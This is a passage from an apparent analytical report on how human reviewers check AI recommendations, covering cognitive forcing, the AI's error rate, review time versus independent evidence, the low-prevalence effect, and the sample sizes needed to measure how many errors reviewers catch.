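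One likely reason for the conflict is how often the AI is wrong. Judging first makes people hold on to their own answers, which helps when they are right and hurts when they are wrong. Suppose an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. Working alone, the reviewer would get a share *a* of those cases right, and would get a share *b* of the AI's correct cases wrong. If the reviewer keeps their own answer more often, without knowing when it is right, the final accuracy rises only if:

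*e* × *a* > (1 − *e*) × *b*

With *a* at 60% and *b* at 20%, judging first would help only if the AI were wrong more than 25% of the time. Yan's AI was wrong half the time, and the puzzle AI's recommendation was wrong or second-best 40% of the time. In the diagnosis trial, the AI alone scored 87%, well above the clinicians who worked without it, so clinicians there had less to gain from defending their own opinions.

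The trainee teachers did better than this simple model predicts, because they gave up few good recommendations. At face value, Yan's percentages show that judging first raised accuracy by 16.2 points when the advice was bad and lowered it by 1 point when the advice was good. Judging first would therefore raise overall accuracy if more than about 6% of the advice was bad. In the earlier example of a benefits system that errs in 2% of cases, it would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points.

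But an office may reasonably care more about some errors than others. If an officer wrongly rejects a proposal to suspend a payment, the claimant keeps getting money while someone takes a second look, but if the officer wrongly approves it, the claimant may miss a rent payment. Judging first could then be worthwhile even if it slightly lowers overall accuracy.

The error rate doesn't explain the heart-sound result, because the AI was always wrong in the final stage and keeping a correct first answer should have helped every time. Perhaps the mismatched sound and display led physicians to a wrong first answer, which they then kept or replaced with the AI's answer, which was also wrong. With only 48 physicians, chance may also account for part of the 13-point gap.

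Some of the conflict arises because researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for different methods. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives examples such as checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to propose an alternative diagnosis. Medical schools also taught cognitive forcing as a habit of mind long before doctors had AI advice, with mixed results. The *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after such training, and another in which medical students did not.

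Forcing can also frustrate reviewers and slow them down. *An Experimental Comparison* reports that the methods that best reduce overreliance are often the ones people find frustrating. In the timed puzzles, answering first took about a third longer (14 seconds).

### Where the gains level off

Extra time can't help a reviewer find evidence that isn't on the screen. In the second experiment on student grades, people working without AI, with 25 seconds per case, were right in 61.8% of the cases the AI got wrong with low confidence, but in only 29.8% of those it got wrong with high confidence. In the high-confidence cases, the facts on the screen probably led most people to the same wrong conclusion as the AI. Giving reviewers five minutes with those facts would be unlikely to raise their accuracy from 29.8% to 90%.

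As a rough model, the share of errors a reviewer catches is the share that the available evidence could expose, multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer finds in the time allowed. More time raises only the second number. More evidence raises the first, but may lower the second, because there is more to read. With invented figures for the benefits office:

| Time per claim | Summary only: could expose 60% of errors | With original documents: could expose 90% |
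|---|---|---|
| 126 seconds | Finds 50% of those, catches 30% | Finds 33% of those, catches 30% |
| 9 minutes | Finds 95% of those, catches 57% | Finds 80% of those, catches 72% |
| 1 hour | Finds all of those, catches 60% | Finds all of those, catches 90% |

At 126 seconds, adding the documents makes no difference. With only the summary, extending the review from 126 seconds to nine minutes nearly doubles the share of errors caught, but extending it to an hour adds only three more percentage points. To catch more than 60%, the office would have to add both documents and time. The model leaves out automation bias, which would lower every figure. It also leaves out overload, which at 126 seconds could make the officer with the documents do worse than the one with only the summary.

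The experiments fit this pattern but cover only part of the curve. Rastogi and colleagues found a fairly steady rise between 10 and 25 seconds, too short a range to show where the rise would flatten. The puzzle experiment compared averages of about 40 and 80 seconds. Cytology technologists missed more abnormalities when they hurried, but that study also covered a narrow range of speeds. None of these results shows whether an officer would catch more errors in nine minutes than in five.

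The case for independent evidence is somewhat stronger. Participants in the student experiment had three facts that the AI lacked, and the trainee teachers could find the flaw in the advice by going back to the scenario. The warning about bathrooms worked because the number of bedrooms was on the screen. Clinicians, by contrast, gained little from seeing a biased model's explanation of its own prediction. These studies differ in too many ways to prove that independence caused the difference, and none of them varied it alone. But they give an organisation good reason to show reviewers the bank statement before it pays for a longer explanation from the AI.

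Independent evidence also has to be reliable. The physicians in the heart-sound study had their own sounds and images, but the researchers had made the two contradict each other. If a claimant's payroll record and bank statement disagree because one of them is wrong, the officer may need to make a phone call rather than spend another ten minutes on the same two documents.

### Rare errors and ordinary working days

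Most of these reviewers worked for much less than a day. The puzzle experiments had median completion times of 37 and 38 minutes, and the student experiments took about half an hour on average. These experiments can't show what happens to someone who has been approving claims all day or answering permission prompts for months.

Participants were often online workers with a few minutes of training, and their answers did not affect anyone's home or job. Experienced professionals may do better. The pathology experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI. But the pathology experts and the heart-sound physicians still accepted wrong answers, even though they knew they were in a study.

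The experiments also contain far more errors than a good system would make. In the first student experiment, 42% of the predictions shown in the test were wrong. Research on visual search has found that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, calls this the low-prevalence effect and warns that tests with deliberately planted errors can overstate how many errors a review detects. Reviewers at work may therefore catch a smaller share of errors than these experiments suggest.

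Researchers use frequent errors because testing reviewers on rare ones would take many more reviews. Suppose an office wants to know whether its officers catch 60% of errors when they spend nine minutes on a claim but only 40% when they spend 126 seconds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 97 errors at each speed. If 2% of proposals are wrong, that means about 4,850 claims at each speed, or 9,700 in all. A laboratory would struggle to pay for that many reviews, but one officer with 200 claims a day handles as many in ten weeks.
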